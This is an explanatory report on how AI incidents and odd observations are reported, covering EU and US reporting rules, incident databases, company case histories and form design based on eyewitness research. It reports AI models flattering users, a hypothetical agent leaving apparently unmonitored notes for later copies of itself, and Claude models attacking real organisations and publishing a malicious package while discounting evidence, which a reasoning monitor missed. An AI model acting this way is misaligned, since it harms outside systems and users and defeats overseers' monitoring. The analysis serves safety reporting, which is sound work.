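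OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI filed no formal report about another security incident, known as RubyGems.

The Commission can also ask questions that are not on any form. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November 2026 the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, where these affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, a concern about a trend rather than a single incident. Open questions like this could bring in observations below the threshold. But the Commission asked only after the incidents had made headlines around the world,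 so its questions were a way to learn more about a known problem.

### What the European forms ask

The draft form for high-risk systems has five sections, beginning with administrative information and details of the system, according to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*. Sidhu and colleagues describe a Commission form with fields for the start, end and detection dates, and for the product's number in an EU database, its serial or batch number, and its software and firmware versions. They cite the form for general-purpose models, but they are probably describing the high-risk draft, because serial numbers and firmware suit a physical product better.

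Most of these fields are structured, but "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?" leave room for judgement. The Commission expects a company to send a first report early and save the definite root cause for the final one, so the company can start with its best guess and correct it later. But the form is still written for cases where something went wrong. The engineer doesn't know whether anything did, so the only honest answer to the first question would be "perhaps nothing".

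The date fields are also hard to fill in. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the form does not define "end date", which could mean the day someone fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. The agent's notes built up over weeks and may still be accumulating, so they have no end date in either sense.

Developers of general-purpose models can follow a voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI and others have signed. Its Commitment 9 sets deadlines of two to 15 days for reporting serious incidents, depending on the harm. Signatories report the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's part in it and a root cause analysis. They also report any related patterns from their monitoring, which can include near misses. A near miss can therefore reach the AI Office as supporting evidence about a serious incident, but Commitment 9 doesn't require companies to report near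 misses separately.

In all of these European schemes the company files the report, so the engineer would have to persuade colleagues, and probably lawyers, to include the notes. Once the high-risk rules apply, a company that only uses a system and identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the system's provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Telling the provider first makes sense because it can investigate the system, but this duty, too, begins only with a serious incident.

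### California's one category without harm

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use essentially the same definition with a 72-hour deadline, and both take effect at the start of 2027. An earlier version of New York's law set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

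Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. Two are unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and loss of control over a model, if either results in death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage.

The remaining kind requires no harm, so it is the only one that could apply to the notes. For it to apply, a model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The model must have done so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

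The notes meet one of these conditions, because the agent wrote them during ordinary work. As far as anyone knows, they don't meet the others. The agent wrote in plain words, in folders where it had permission to write, and nobody has seen it avoid a control. The company might have to report the notes if an investigation found that copies of the agent were using them to hide work from a monitor, but the law gives it no reason to investigate.

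Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, found the same difficulty with the Hugging Face attack. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or may just have used every available means to complete the task. The test was meant to measure their hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest point to establish was whether the attack showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

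The category is narrower than it sounds because an event must meet every condition. If each of three doubtful conditions had an independent 60% chance of being met, all three would be met only about 22% of the time (0.6³ ≈ 0.22). Arnold and Llerena argue that the law gets the order wrong, because telling whether a model was deceptive often requires more information, which reports are supposed to provide. Fischer and Presta write that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the definition.

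The form is more open than the definition. California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs an online portal where both developers and members of the public can submit these reports confidentially, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The engineer could therefore report directly to the state, which the European forms do not allow. SB 53 requires the reporting mechanism to cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the event involved the company's internal use of a model.

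That list doesn't require reporters to choose from a set of incident types, so an unforeseen event can't end up under the nearest heading. The question about reasons allows interpretation, but only of whether the event meets the legal definition, and the engineer would have to answer that it probably doesn't. Arnold and Llerena also complain that such reports contain very little. A brief summary could mention the notes but leave out the words that worried the engineer.

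Large developers must also send California a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. Because the agent wrote the notes during internal use, they could appear in a summary if the company's assessors thought they mattered. This is the most likely way for the notes to reach a regulator under these laws. But the regulator would read only a summary of an assessment, so the engineer's own account would probably be lost.

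### Why regulators keep the threshold high

Some companies published safety information before California passed its law, but Cal OES says that not all of them gave consistent and sufficient reports, so it calls for reporting that is "mandatory, standardized, and objective". A state that wants to compare companies has good reason to ask for this, because a developer that reported every odd text file would otherwise look more dangerous than a less open one that reported only deaths.

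The European Commission gives several aims for its form, including early detection of risks, accountability, quick action and public trust. A low reporting threshold helps with early detection, but accountability calls for a clear threshold, because it would be unfair to punish a company for not reporting something the law never clearly described. A vague duty backed by penalties could also lead to defensive filing, as it has in banking.

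Sidhu and colleagues note that a wider reporting duty would burden both companies and authorities, particularly if people have to review the reports by hand. The burden depends on the number of reports. Suppose 20 developers each sent one odd observation a day, or 7,300 a year in total. At 14 minutes each, the time that NASA's budget was estimated to pay for, reading them would take about 1,700 hours, roughly one person's working year. A regulator could employ someone to do that, but its staff could not read everything if the companies' monitoring software sent thousands of alerts a day.

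Arnold and Llerena suggest making the threshold depend on how much work a report requires. A law that requires only a date and a summary can cover many kinds of event, and lawmakers can keep narrow definitions for disclosures that take more work. They would require a report when information is likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of a risk, for example because it is unexpected. That standard would probably cover the notes, but it is vague, so they want an agency to be able to refine it, for example by removing events from the list once people understand them well.

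### Wider definitions with more boxes

The OECD's definition of an incident is wider than the EU's in some respects. It covers harm to communities and breaches of labour and intellectual property rights, and it does not always require the harm to be serious. But some harm must have happened, so the agent's notes still don't qualify.

If they had qualified, the OECD's criteria would have suited them better than the European form. The OECD's criteria include the AI system's degree of autonomy and whether several systems interacted, which is what the engineer is wondering about. The reporter says whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, can choose categories such as overreliance, intentional misuse and human error, and can explain any failure in the data, the model or the system. The named categories mostly describe what people do wrong with AI. If an agent did something nobody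 asked for, the reporter would have to record it as a failure of the model or system, provided they were willing to call it a failure.

The criteria also list specific groups an incident might affect, such as "children" and "trade unions", whereas the Commission's form concentrates on users. The list can remind a reporter of someone they had forgotten, but it also adds work when they are reporting something that has affected nobody.

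Dixon and Frase's proposal for CSET has the widest scope. It counts near misses as incidents and would make companies report all of them, whatever their severity. The form would cover the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the surrounding context. It would also record how often the harm happens, whether anyone can put it right, and how much choice people had about being exposed to it. The technical data would draw on documents that developers already write, such as model cards, which summarise what a model is for and how well it performs.

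Even this form begins by asking whether the event caused harm or could have. The notes perhaps could if they are messages that nobody monitors, but not if they are ordinary programmers' comments. The engineer would be reporting them to find out which they are, but has to answer the harm question before knowing whether a report is due.

### A template that separates behaviour from causes

Sidhu and colleagues list how to balance structured categories and open text as an unsolved problem. They warn that open questions with too little guidance may produce uninformative reports unless a formal investigation follows, which fits what the Australian hospitals found. In their template, most questions that need an explanation have a line of guidance beneath them.

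The engineer could easily complete much of this template. Each date can be marked "known", "estimated" or "unknown", which suits notes that appeared over several weeks. The reporter can mark the report as initial and add to it later under the same number. The reporter can also describe in free text how people were using the system, how much autonomy it had and what tools it could access.

Some of the structured fields fit less well. The list of intended uses includes facial recognition, hiring and autonomous vehicles, but not writing software, so the engineer would have to choose "other". The template also appears to require the reporter's full name, which may deter someone who is already afraid of looking foolish. The impact section asks who was affected, how, and by which type of harm. The types of harm run from physical harm to damaged reputations and end with "other", with no option for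 "none" or "not known", although the number of people affected can be entered as unknown.

In the description field, reporters state what the system did or failed to do, following the instruction "Describe observable system behaviour. Avoid causal explanations." A later field is for suspected contributing factors in the reporter's own words, next to a list that includes "unknown". This separation is sensible because readers can see what happened before learning what the reporter thinks caused it, and can disagree with the explanation without doubting the facts. A separate question about causes may also prompt reporters to give the explanations that the Australian reports lacked.

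The engineer's main point, that the notes seem meant for a later copy of the agent, is neither observable behaviour nor a cause. Someone who follows the instruction strictly might write "the agent created text files in a shared folder", which leaves out their apparent purpose. Copying the wording of the notes into the field would follow the instruction and keep the evidence, but the guidance doesn't suggest this. The causes field covers why the behaviour occurred, but no field covers what the reporter thinks it might mean or why it seemed worth reporting.

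Sidhu and colleagues present the template as a starting point and report no trial of it. They are more explicit about novelty in their guidelines for monitoring software, which often hides repeated alerts to avoid overwhelming staff. They write that the software must never suppress new types of anomaly.

### Reporting a flaw before there is an incident

Wei and Heim distinguish between hazards, situations, near misses and harm events. A hazard is a condition of the system. It becomes a situation when the system interacts with the outside world, which can then lead to a near miss or a harm event. Wei and Heim use "incident" only for near misses and harm events, and call a hazard an issue or a flaw.

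It is a hazard if the agent's copies can pass messages that nobody monitors. Using such an agent on a customer's project creates a situation. If one copy passes on the customer's password and a colleague deletes the note in time, that is a near miss. The engineer may have found a hazard, but the European and American laws mostly apply only at the last stage.

In 2025 Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard report that outside researchers could use to tell AI companies about flaws in general-purpose systems, much as security researchers report weaknesses in software. The report doesn't require that anyone was harmed, so the notes fit better here than under any of the laws. The engineer would still have to present them as a flaw, though. A security researcher can often prove a weakness by exploiting it again, but the engineer may be unable to make the agent write such notes a second time.

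Wei and Heim think the designers of a reporting system face seven choices: its goal, who sends and receives reports, whether it covers safety, rights or security, which stage of harm it covers, whether reporting is mandatory, who learns the reporter's identity, and what happens after a report is made. NASA's aviation system is voluntary and confidential, takes reports from staff, accepts reports of hazards, and is meant for learning. None of the AI laws described here combines these features. California's portal comes closest because the public can use it voluntarily and confidentially, but it is for critical safety incidents.

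Reports from different groups can also add to one another. Wei and Heim cite a study of wildlife collisions in US aviation, in which the FAA's air traffic staff supplied only 7% of the reports in its database but added information to another 7% that other people had already reported. Similarly, a customer who noticed that an agent seemed to remember an earlier job might not recognise a hazard, but could give the engineer's report some support.

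### Public databases

Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, which accepts an "alleged harm or near harm event" involving AI. The word "alleged" lowers the standard of proof. But each incident needs supporting public reports, which the engineer's notes lack. Similarly, the OECD's monitor gathers cases from the news, and the AIAAIC Repository, another public collection, defines an incident as an event that has become public.

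The AI Incident Database is unusual in applying several taxonomies rather than a single official one, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. One taxonomy sorts incidents by the harm they caused, and another records the system's goal, its method and the technical cause of the failure. Two more come from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One sorts incidents by subject area, and the other records whether a person or an AI was responsible for the incident, whether it was intentional and when it occurred.

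An incident whose harm fits no category may still have a recognisable cause that an analyst can search for. Sidhu and colleagues see variety as useful for taxonomies but harmful for legal definitions, which determine who has to do what. Classifying incidents under several taxonomies takes a lot of work, and none of them covers the whole database, so a search by category finds only the incidents that somebody has put in that category.

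*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer collection that concentrates on agents. The team gathered 602 candidates from 17 kinds of source, merged the duplicates and ended up with 487 records, each with a source and a supporting quotation. They then compared the records with a list of ten types of risk to AI agents, compiled by OWASP, a software security organisation. They marked 36 records as outside the list's scope and assigned each of the other 451 to at least one type.

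Marking records that a taxonomy does not cover is better than forcing them into a category, but here the mark doesn't identify novel observations. The OWASP list covers software agents, while the registry also accepts autonomous machines, so the 36 records are probably mostly about vehicles and robots. A record of a software agent doing something new would fall within the list's scope and therefore get a code. As with the pandemic reports, which all fitted the Cardiff taxonomy, it is hard to tell from full coverage whether the categories are good or merely broad.

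The registry records doubt more carefully. Its curator had to judge whether the agent had acted in each case, or whether, for example, a person had acted on its output. The registry flags 113 of these judgements as debatable, which let Kumar and colleagues check whether the doubtful cases affected their results. Of the 380 records in which they judged that the agent had acted, 124 (33%) involved real harm. The figure is 32% without the debatable records, and ranges from 27% to 42% if all the debatable records are reassigned in whichever way lowers or raises it most. The flag makes it possible to count uncertain cases without presenting them as certain, but it covers only one field. A second person reviewed every record but could see the existing labels, so nobody knows how often two coders working separately would agree.

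The engineer's notes would probably fall within the registry's scope, since an AI agent acted through its tools and the registry includes events that harmed no one. The only obstacle is that they have no public source. Kumar and colleagues keep such leads in a separate file, which held 52 when they froze the collection, and leave them out of every statistic. Someone would have to publish an account of the notes to move them out of that file, and so far only people at the engineer's company know they exist.

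## How have AI companies handled observations that matched no measure?

People have noticed odd behaviour in AI systems before anyone had a measure for it, and some of their accounts are public. Most of these accounts became public only after something had gone wrong, which limits what we can conclude from them.

### A complaint on a support forum

On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user in India named Deepa Gupta wrote on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot called Sydney. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) reports that the bot turned rude after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia. When Gupta mentioned reporting it, the bot said that nobody would listen. Mollman could not confirm that the replies were genuine, but they resemble what many people saw in February 2023, when Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine. Microsoft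 confirmed that Sydney was a forerunner of that chatbot and that testing had begun in India in late 2020.

Another forum user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative replied that she wasn't sure she understood the post and asked whether it was about Bing (Matsakis, 2023, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*). That is a reasonable first question for someone who has to send each post to the right product team. But there is no sign in the press accounts that the post went any further until 20 February 2023, when a data specialist outside Microsoft drew attention to it.

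A day earlier Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of web services, had written that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later accepted that his team had missed some cases. A reader quoted a longer version of his remark on the AI researcher Gary Marcus's newsletter. In it, Parakhin said the team had been concentrating on accuracy, security and "RAI issues" (responsible AI). His figure of zero therefore covered only the complaints that the team had recognised in the places where it looked.

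Microsoft could have foreseen an abusive chatbot, because in 2016 it had withdrawn an earlier one, Tay, within 24 hours of launching it for posting racist messages. Matsakis excuses the executives for not reading a few forum posts, but thinks they should have expected something like this. Microsoft's chief technology officer said that problems like Sydney's would be impossible to discover in the lab. He may be right, but a user had found this one outside the lab three months earlier.

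The company's staff also relied on informal routes. A New Yorker article quoted in *OpenAI #16*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reports that Microsoft released an early version of ChatGPT in India without completing a required safety review. An OpenAI board member learned of this only because an employee took her aside after a meeting. Gupta's post nearly disappeared when the forum went offline, but Willison (2023) links to an archived copy in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*.

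### Emails from happy users

In March 2025, OpenAI's leaders received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. These emails were harder to recognise as a warning because the people who wrote them were delighted. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes what followed, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. A form for reporting problems would have caught none of these messages, because the writers thought something wonderful had happened.

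Sam Altman, the chief executive, forwarded the emails to a few colleagues and asked them to look into them. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said this alerted the company to behaviour it hadn't seen before. An informal channel worked, at least at first, because the users wrote to the company's leaders and Altman found the messages strange enough to pass on.

OpenAI still couldn't tell how common such conversations were. Its investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases in which people had a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died.

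After OpenAI released a newer model in August 2025, its safety team analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people. Some of them would have had these symptoms without a chatbot, so this is not the number of people ChatGPT harmed. Casual reading would not have been enough to find the pattern, because at that rate a random sample of 1,000 users has only about an even chance of including at least one such person (1 − 0.9993¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.50).

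Some people at OpenAI already knew of the danger. In 2020, staff had studied Replika, an app that used the company's technology to create AI companions, and seen distressed users write that they needed their companions to manage depression. Employees argued about it in memos and on Slack. OpenAI and Replika stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for "adult content". Emotional dependence, which is much harder to define than sexual content, emerged again in 2025. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, said that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

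### The update that felt slightly off

A month after the emails, OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT. Before a launch, experienced staff talk to each new version to catch problems that automated tests miss, which the company calls "vibe checks". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that some of these testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide what to do with that impression.

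OpenAI's updated model did well on the automated tests, and users liked it in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group given the new version with everyone else's. OpenAI considered whether subjective remarks alone were enough reason to hold back an update with good results, and decided to launch. It finished releasing the update on 25 April. By that Sunday it was clear that the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged their anger. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and started restoring an earlier version on Monday.

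OpenAI let good test results outweigh its testers' suspicion, but those results were weaker evidence than they seemed. The launch process had no test for sycophancy, so the automated scores could not have revealed it. The A/B test was also a poor check, because people tend to like flattery. If a flattering model and a better one are equally likely to please users, a good A/B result should leave the testers' suspicion as strong as before.

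The two accounts differ on how specific the testers were. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for the model's behaviour had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. Both could be true if the Slack discussion never became part of the formal test results. In that case, the people making the decision were told that the model "felt off", while a precise diagnosis was available on Slack. The behaviour already had a name, since OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy and its competitor Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

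OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, promised fixes such as better training techniques and stronger guardrails. The longer account, published on 2 May, also promised to change how the company makes decisions:

- It would formally approve the model's behaviour before each launch, and block a launch because of qualitative signals even when the A/B results looked good.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing and add tests for sycophancy.
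- In some cases, it would let volunteers try a model early and comment on it.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The first promise matters most for interpretive observations, and it is the hardest to keep. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A company has to weigh a tester's unease against targets like that one. Altman also counted the restored version among the updates that had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, so restoring it did not fully solve the problem.

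This incident would have been hard to record on a form with a fixed list of causes. OpenAI thought the problem might have come from a combination of several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that the cause wasn't obvious even to OpenAI. They propose a list of likely causes for incident reports, but would let reporters and investigators add new ones.

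### What "unauthorised access" leaves out

Anthropic had records of the incidents it disclosed in 2026 but at first misjudged what they meant. Claude models in hacking exercises had broken into real organisations' systems. Their instructions said that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration in a partner's test environment had left them connected. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and reported three incidents on 30 July. It later found a fourth among transcripts that the search had missed. A scan of about 481 million transcripts then found nothing else as serious. Software can run such searches because internet access leaves recognisable traces, such as public web addresses.

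"Unauthorised access" is an accurate code for all of these incidents and would be enough for counting them or deciding whom to notify, but it would have made three quite different cases look the same. Anthropic described the differences in an assessment that September.

| Model | Code | What the transcript added |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Unauthorised access | Its reasoning kept calling the real internet a simulation, and it continued the attack |
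| An internal research model | Unauthorised access | It tested whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and stopped when it found out |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Unauthorised access | Its reasoning identified the target as a real company but assumed the exercise included it |

In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures because the models' written reasoning regularly described their surroundings as simulated. In September it withdrew that interpretation and said it should not have relied only on what Claude said it believed. It now faulted the models for tending to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue, and for being willing to risk harm to finish a task.

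Mythos 5 gave the most cause for concern. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation, and they classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. The model's reasoning during the incident had clearly treated only about 1% as real, described 72% as simulated, and not addressed the question for the other 27%.

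That comparison is a little unfair to the model, because the copies had to answer a direct question and had not been told at the start that everything was simulated. But a second experiment supports the same conclusion. Anthropic reran the incident from just before the model committed to its plan, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. The model stopped uploading the package by the original route only when there was an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet.

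The remedy depends on which reading is right. If the incidents were operational failures, disconnecting the test environment would be enough. If the model discounts evidence that conflicts with what it is trying to do, the company also has to change how it trains and tests models, and possibly how it monitors them. Anthropic found that a new monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor concluded from that reasoning that nothing was real.

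Anthropic's second reading is still an interpretation, and the company is judging its own product. It used language models to grade many of the results and calls its evidence about the model's internal state weak. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate. METR can do this, and Anthropic could revise its own view within weeks, because the full transcripts still exist. Ezell and colleagues note that public incident databases usually lack a model's written reasoning. An outsider with only the code and the July summary could not have questioned either.

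### Where can staff take an odd observation?

These observations came through a support forum, emails to executives, hands-on testing and a search of old transcripts, and none arrived on an incident form. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that companies depend on people to notice problems. In Microsoft's records from June 2020 to February 2024, engineers and customers, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of incidents in other cloud services.

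People's reports were also more reliable. In the AI services, 6.6% of them were false alarms, compared with 11.0% of the monitors' alerts. Excluding false alarms, people reported roughly 39% of the incidents. But their reports more often went to the wrong team first, and engineers took longer to resolve them.

Chen and colleagues say the share was high partly because the services were new, with nearly half still in development or preview. Many of the monitors were also adapted from tools for other kinds of service. Monitors have probably improved since. Most of the serious incidents were slow or failed services, which are easy to recognize. However, 14.5% involved bad output from a model that was otherwise running normally, and users often had to report those.

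Companies have published less about where their own staff can take an observation. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers. Six clearly described a channel for reporting problems, largely for users and outside researchers. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the Emirati company G42 clearly described a way to escalate concerns or a way for staff to blow the whistle. Microsoft and the start-up Magic were vague about this, and Amazon, Cohere, Google DeepMind, Meta and NVIDIA mentioned neither. Any of the 11 may do more internally than its framework describes.

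A whistleblowing channel is a poor fit for the engineer with the agent's notes because it exists to protect people who allege wrongdoing, and the engineer isn't accusing anybody. At xAI, for example, employees can anonymously report that the company isn't following its risk management framework, but the notes don't violate that framework. Anthropic's arrangements look more suitable because its staff can raise AI safety concerns through three main channels, and only the anonymous one is specifically for possible violations of the company's safety commitments. Sidhu and colleagues don't say who reads these reports or what happens to one that fits no category.

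Sidhu and colleagues also found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI. OpenAI's vibe checks come closest to a regular procedure for interpretive observations, because they give experienced people time to form an impression and somewhere to report it. But they happen before a launch, so they would not cover an agent already working inside the company.

Staff may know more than any of these channels collect. In June 2025 OpenAI's head of safety systems gave an internal talk about protecting vulnerable users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that employees approached him afterwards, at lunch or on Slack, and that some described the difficult experiences of relatives and friends. Nobody has established whether they had raised these experiences earlier. If they had not, they may have kept quiet for the usual reasons, or they may not have seen a personal matter as information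 about a product until a senior colleague described it that way.

### The warnings that came to nothing

People found all of these cases by starting with a failure and looking back for someone who had noticed it. They found Gupta's post because Bing's chatbot was already in the news. Reporters asked OpenAI's staff about the testers' unease after the update had failed and families had sued. Nobody looks for a forum post about a chatbot that turned out to be fine, or for a tester who disliked an update that caused no trouble.

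How seriously a company should take a tester's warning that an update feels off depends on how often testers say the same about good updates. Suppose that one update in five is seriously flawed, and that testers say something feels off about 90% of the flawed ones. If they also say it about 10% of the good ones, an update that feels off has a 69% chance of being flawed. If they say it about 60% of the good ones, the chance is only 27%, not much higher than the 20% chance for any update. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year before its account, but it did not say how many of the others had felt off to somebody.

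The false alarm rate in Microsoft's records is 6.6%, but it can't supply the missing figure because it covers only reports that somebody thought solid enough to file as an incident, mostly about faults that an engineer could confirm. Vague remarks on Slack or in a corridor never entered those records, and they may be wrong far more often.

When a company listens to uneasy testers and delays a launch to fix a fault, there is no scandal and usually no published account. Public cases therefore probably exaggerate both how often hunches are right and how often companies ignore them. A company could measure both rates for itself, but only if it recorded each remark before anyone knew the outcome, as nurses at the Mayo Clinic did with their worries.

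## How should an AI incident form be built?

To record a tester's unease before anyone knows the outcome, a company needs a form with room for it. Most incident forms begin with dates, systems and harm, so a tester who has only a bad feeling about an update has little to fill in. Psychologists who study eyewitnesses have worked on a similar problem, and have run experiments on forms designed to get a full account from a witness who fills them in alone.

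### Forms for eyewitnesses

Police can rarely interview every witness to a crime straight away, and people forget details quickly. *Protecting Eyewitness Evidence* (Gabbert, Hope and Fisher, 2009) therefore tested the Self-Administered Interview, a booklet that witnesses complete by themselves. Witnesses first mentally return to the scene, then write down everything they remember without guessing. They then respond to prompts about what the people involved looked like, draw a sketch, and answer questions about details they may not think to mention, such as the lighting.

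In the first experiment, 55 people watched a film of an attempted car break-in. Those who used the booklet reported 70.7 correct details on average, compared with 41.5 for those given a plain form with general instructions to be complete and accurate. People questioned by a trained interviewer reported 84.5, which was not significantly more than the booklet group. Accuracy was similar, at 89% for the booklet, 91% for the plain form and 93% for the interview. In the second experiment, 42 people saw the film and wrote an account a week later. Those who had also spent about half an hour on the booklet on the first day gave 62.0 correct details, and the others gave 45.9.

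Horry, Hughes and colleagues pooled 17 such comparisons of first accounts in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Self-Administered Interview©* (2020). Compared with a free account, the booklet added about 23 correct details and 3.3 wrong ones, so roughly 87% of the additional details were right. Overall accuracy fell by about two percentage points. The gain in correct details was large in the 14 comparisons with a free account but small and not significant in the three with another structured form. This suggests that prompts help and that the booklet's wording may matter less, though three comparisons are too few to establish that.

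Two of the five people who wrote that review created the booklet, and studies with a higher risk of bias tended to find larger gains. In *The efficacy of the Self-Administered Interview*, Bird, Wiener and colleagues (2024) reviewed 22 studies and saw several benefits, but thought there were too few studies to say whether the booklet is an effective interviewing tool. It is also unclear whether the booklet helps later memory. Bird, Wiener and Attard-Johnson report two experiments in *The efficacy of the Self-Administered Interview in minimising the misinformation effect*, where the booklet improved the first account but didn't lead to more correct information after a delay. This matters less to an AI company than to a court, because the company can keep the first account and work from that.

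The form can be online. *Examining the efficacy of a digital version of the Self-Administered Interview* (Gabbert, Hope and colleagues, 2021) found no difference between paper, computer and phone in the quantity or accuracy of the information people reported.

*The Self-Administered Witness Interview Tool (SAW-IT)* (MacLean, Gabbert and Hope, 2019) adapted the booklet for workplace accidents, which brings it closer to an incident form. The analysis covered 104 students who had watched a video of a forklift truck hitting someone at a blind corner in a timber yard. Some used the new form, and others a one-page form modelled on one from an international construction company.

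| Average per witness | New form | One-page form |
|---|---|---|
| Correct details | 19.99 | 14.30 |
| Wrong or invented details | 3.24 | 2.55 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| Opinions | 10.85 | 3.95 |

The last row, on opinions, is the most interesting for interpretive observations. An opinion was any subjective assertion, such as that the driver was going too fast. Witnesses with the new form gave nearly three times as many opinions, although the form repeatedly reminded them not to guess. The difference was greatest for procedures and resources, which a video can hardly show. Witnesses offered almost no facts about these with either form, but gave 2.54 opinions with the new one and 0.12 with the old. An investigator could learn from the new form that a witness had wondered whether the yard had a rule about blind corners, but not whether the rule existed.

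MacLean and colleagues did not check whether the opinions were right, and they warn that a witness's opinion can sway investigators. Their one-page form was also open-ended and asked for specific, descriptive answers, so the experiment tests the effect of adding prompts to free text, not free text against menus. It can't show which prompts made the difference. Participants also didn't have to decide whether the forklift accident was worth reporting.

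The new form was harder to use. Of the 45 people who used it, 18 were unsure at some point what to do, compared with 9 of the 58 who used the one-page form. Half of the 18 blamed a checklist. The new form may also make reports less accurate. *Improving workplace incident investigations by enhancing memory recall* (MacLean, Stinson and colleagues, 2011) reports that an earlier workplace form based on the same kind of psychology produced more correct information but at a lower accuracy rate.

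### Eight questions, with the categories last

An AI company's form could use the same order, starting with an account in the reporter's own words, followed by prompts and then a list. In the table, experimental support comes from trials that gave comparable people different forms or questions, and observational support comes from real reports, interviews and case histories. "Reasoned" support rests on argument.

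| | Question | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What happened? Start at the beginning and use your own words. | Experimental, from surveys |
| 2 | What exactly did you see? Paste or attach the original text, output or log. | Observational |
| 3 | What do you think it might mean? What else could explain it? | Observational |
| 4 | How likely is it, from 0 to 100%, that this matters? What should someone check? | Observational for the number, reasoned for the check |
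| 5 | If someone filed this under an ordinary heading, what would the heading leave out? | Reasoned |
| 6 | Is there anything relevant that no question has covered? | Experimental, but only as one part of the witness forms |
| 7 | When did it happen, which system was it, was anyone harmed, and how did you notice? "Don't know" is a valid answer. | Observational |
| 8 | Do any of these categories fit? Choose one, several or none. | Experimental, from surveys |

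The account comes first because people who see a list of options tend to stay within it, as the survey experiments found. The software should hide the categories until the reporter has finished questions 1 to 7, then lock those answers. Reporters who remember another detail after seeing the list can add it in a separate box with its own time stamp.

Background information can also bias how witnesses explain an incident. MacLean and colleagues showed all their witnesses the same video, then told some that the forklift driver had a poor safety record and others that his record was clean. The first group attributed 47% of the cause to the driver, compared with 27% in the second. A form that opened with "similar incidents" or the company's current theory could have a similar effect, so an engineer should write the account before searching the database.

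Questions 2 and 3 separate the evidence from the reporter's interpretation of it. The template by Sidhu and colleagues has no field for interpretation, and the Australian hospital reports suggest that people leave it out unless someone asks for it. The audit of existing AI reporting forms in *FLARE-AI* (2026) sets a useful standard by counting only the information a form explicitly requests, even if people could add more in a free-text field.

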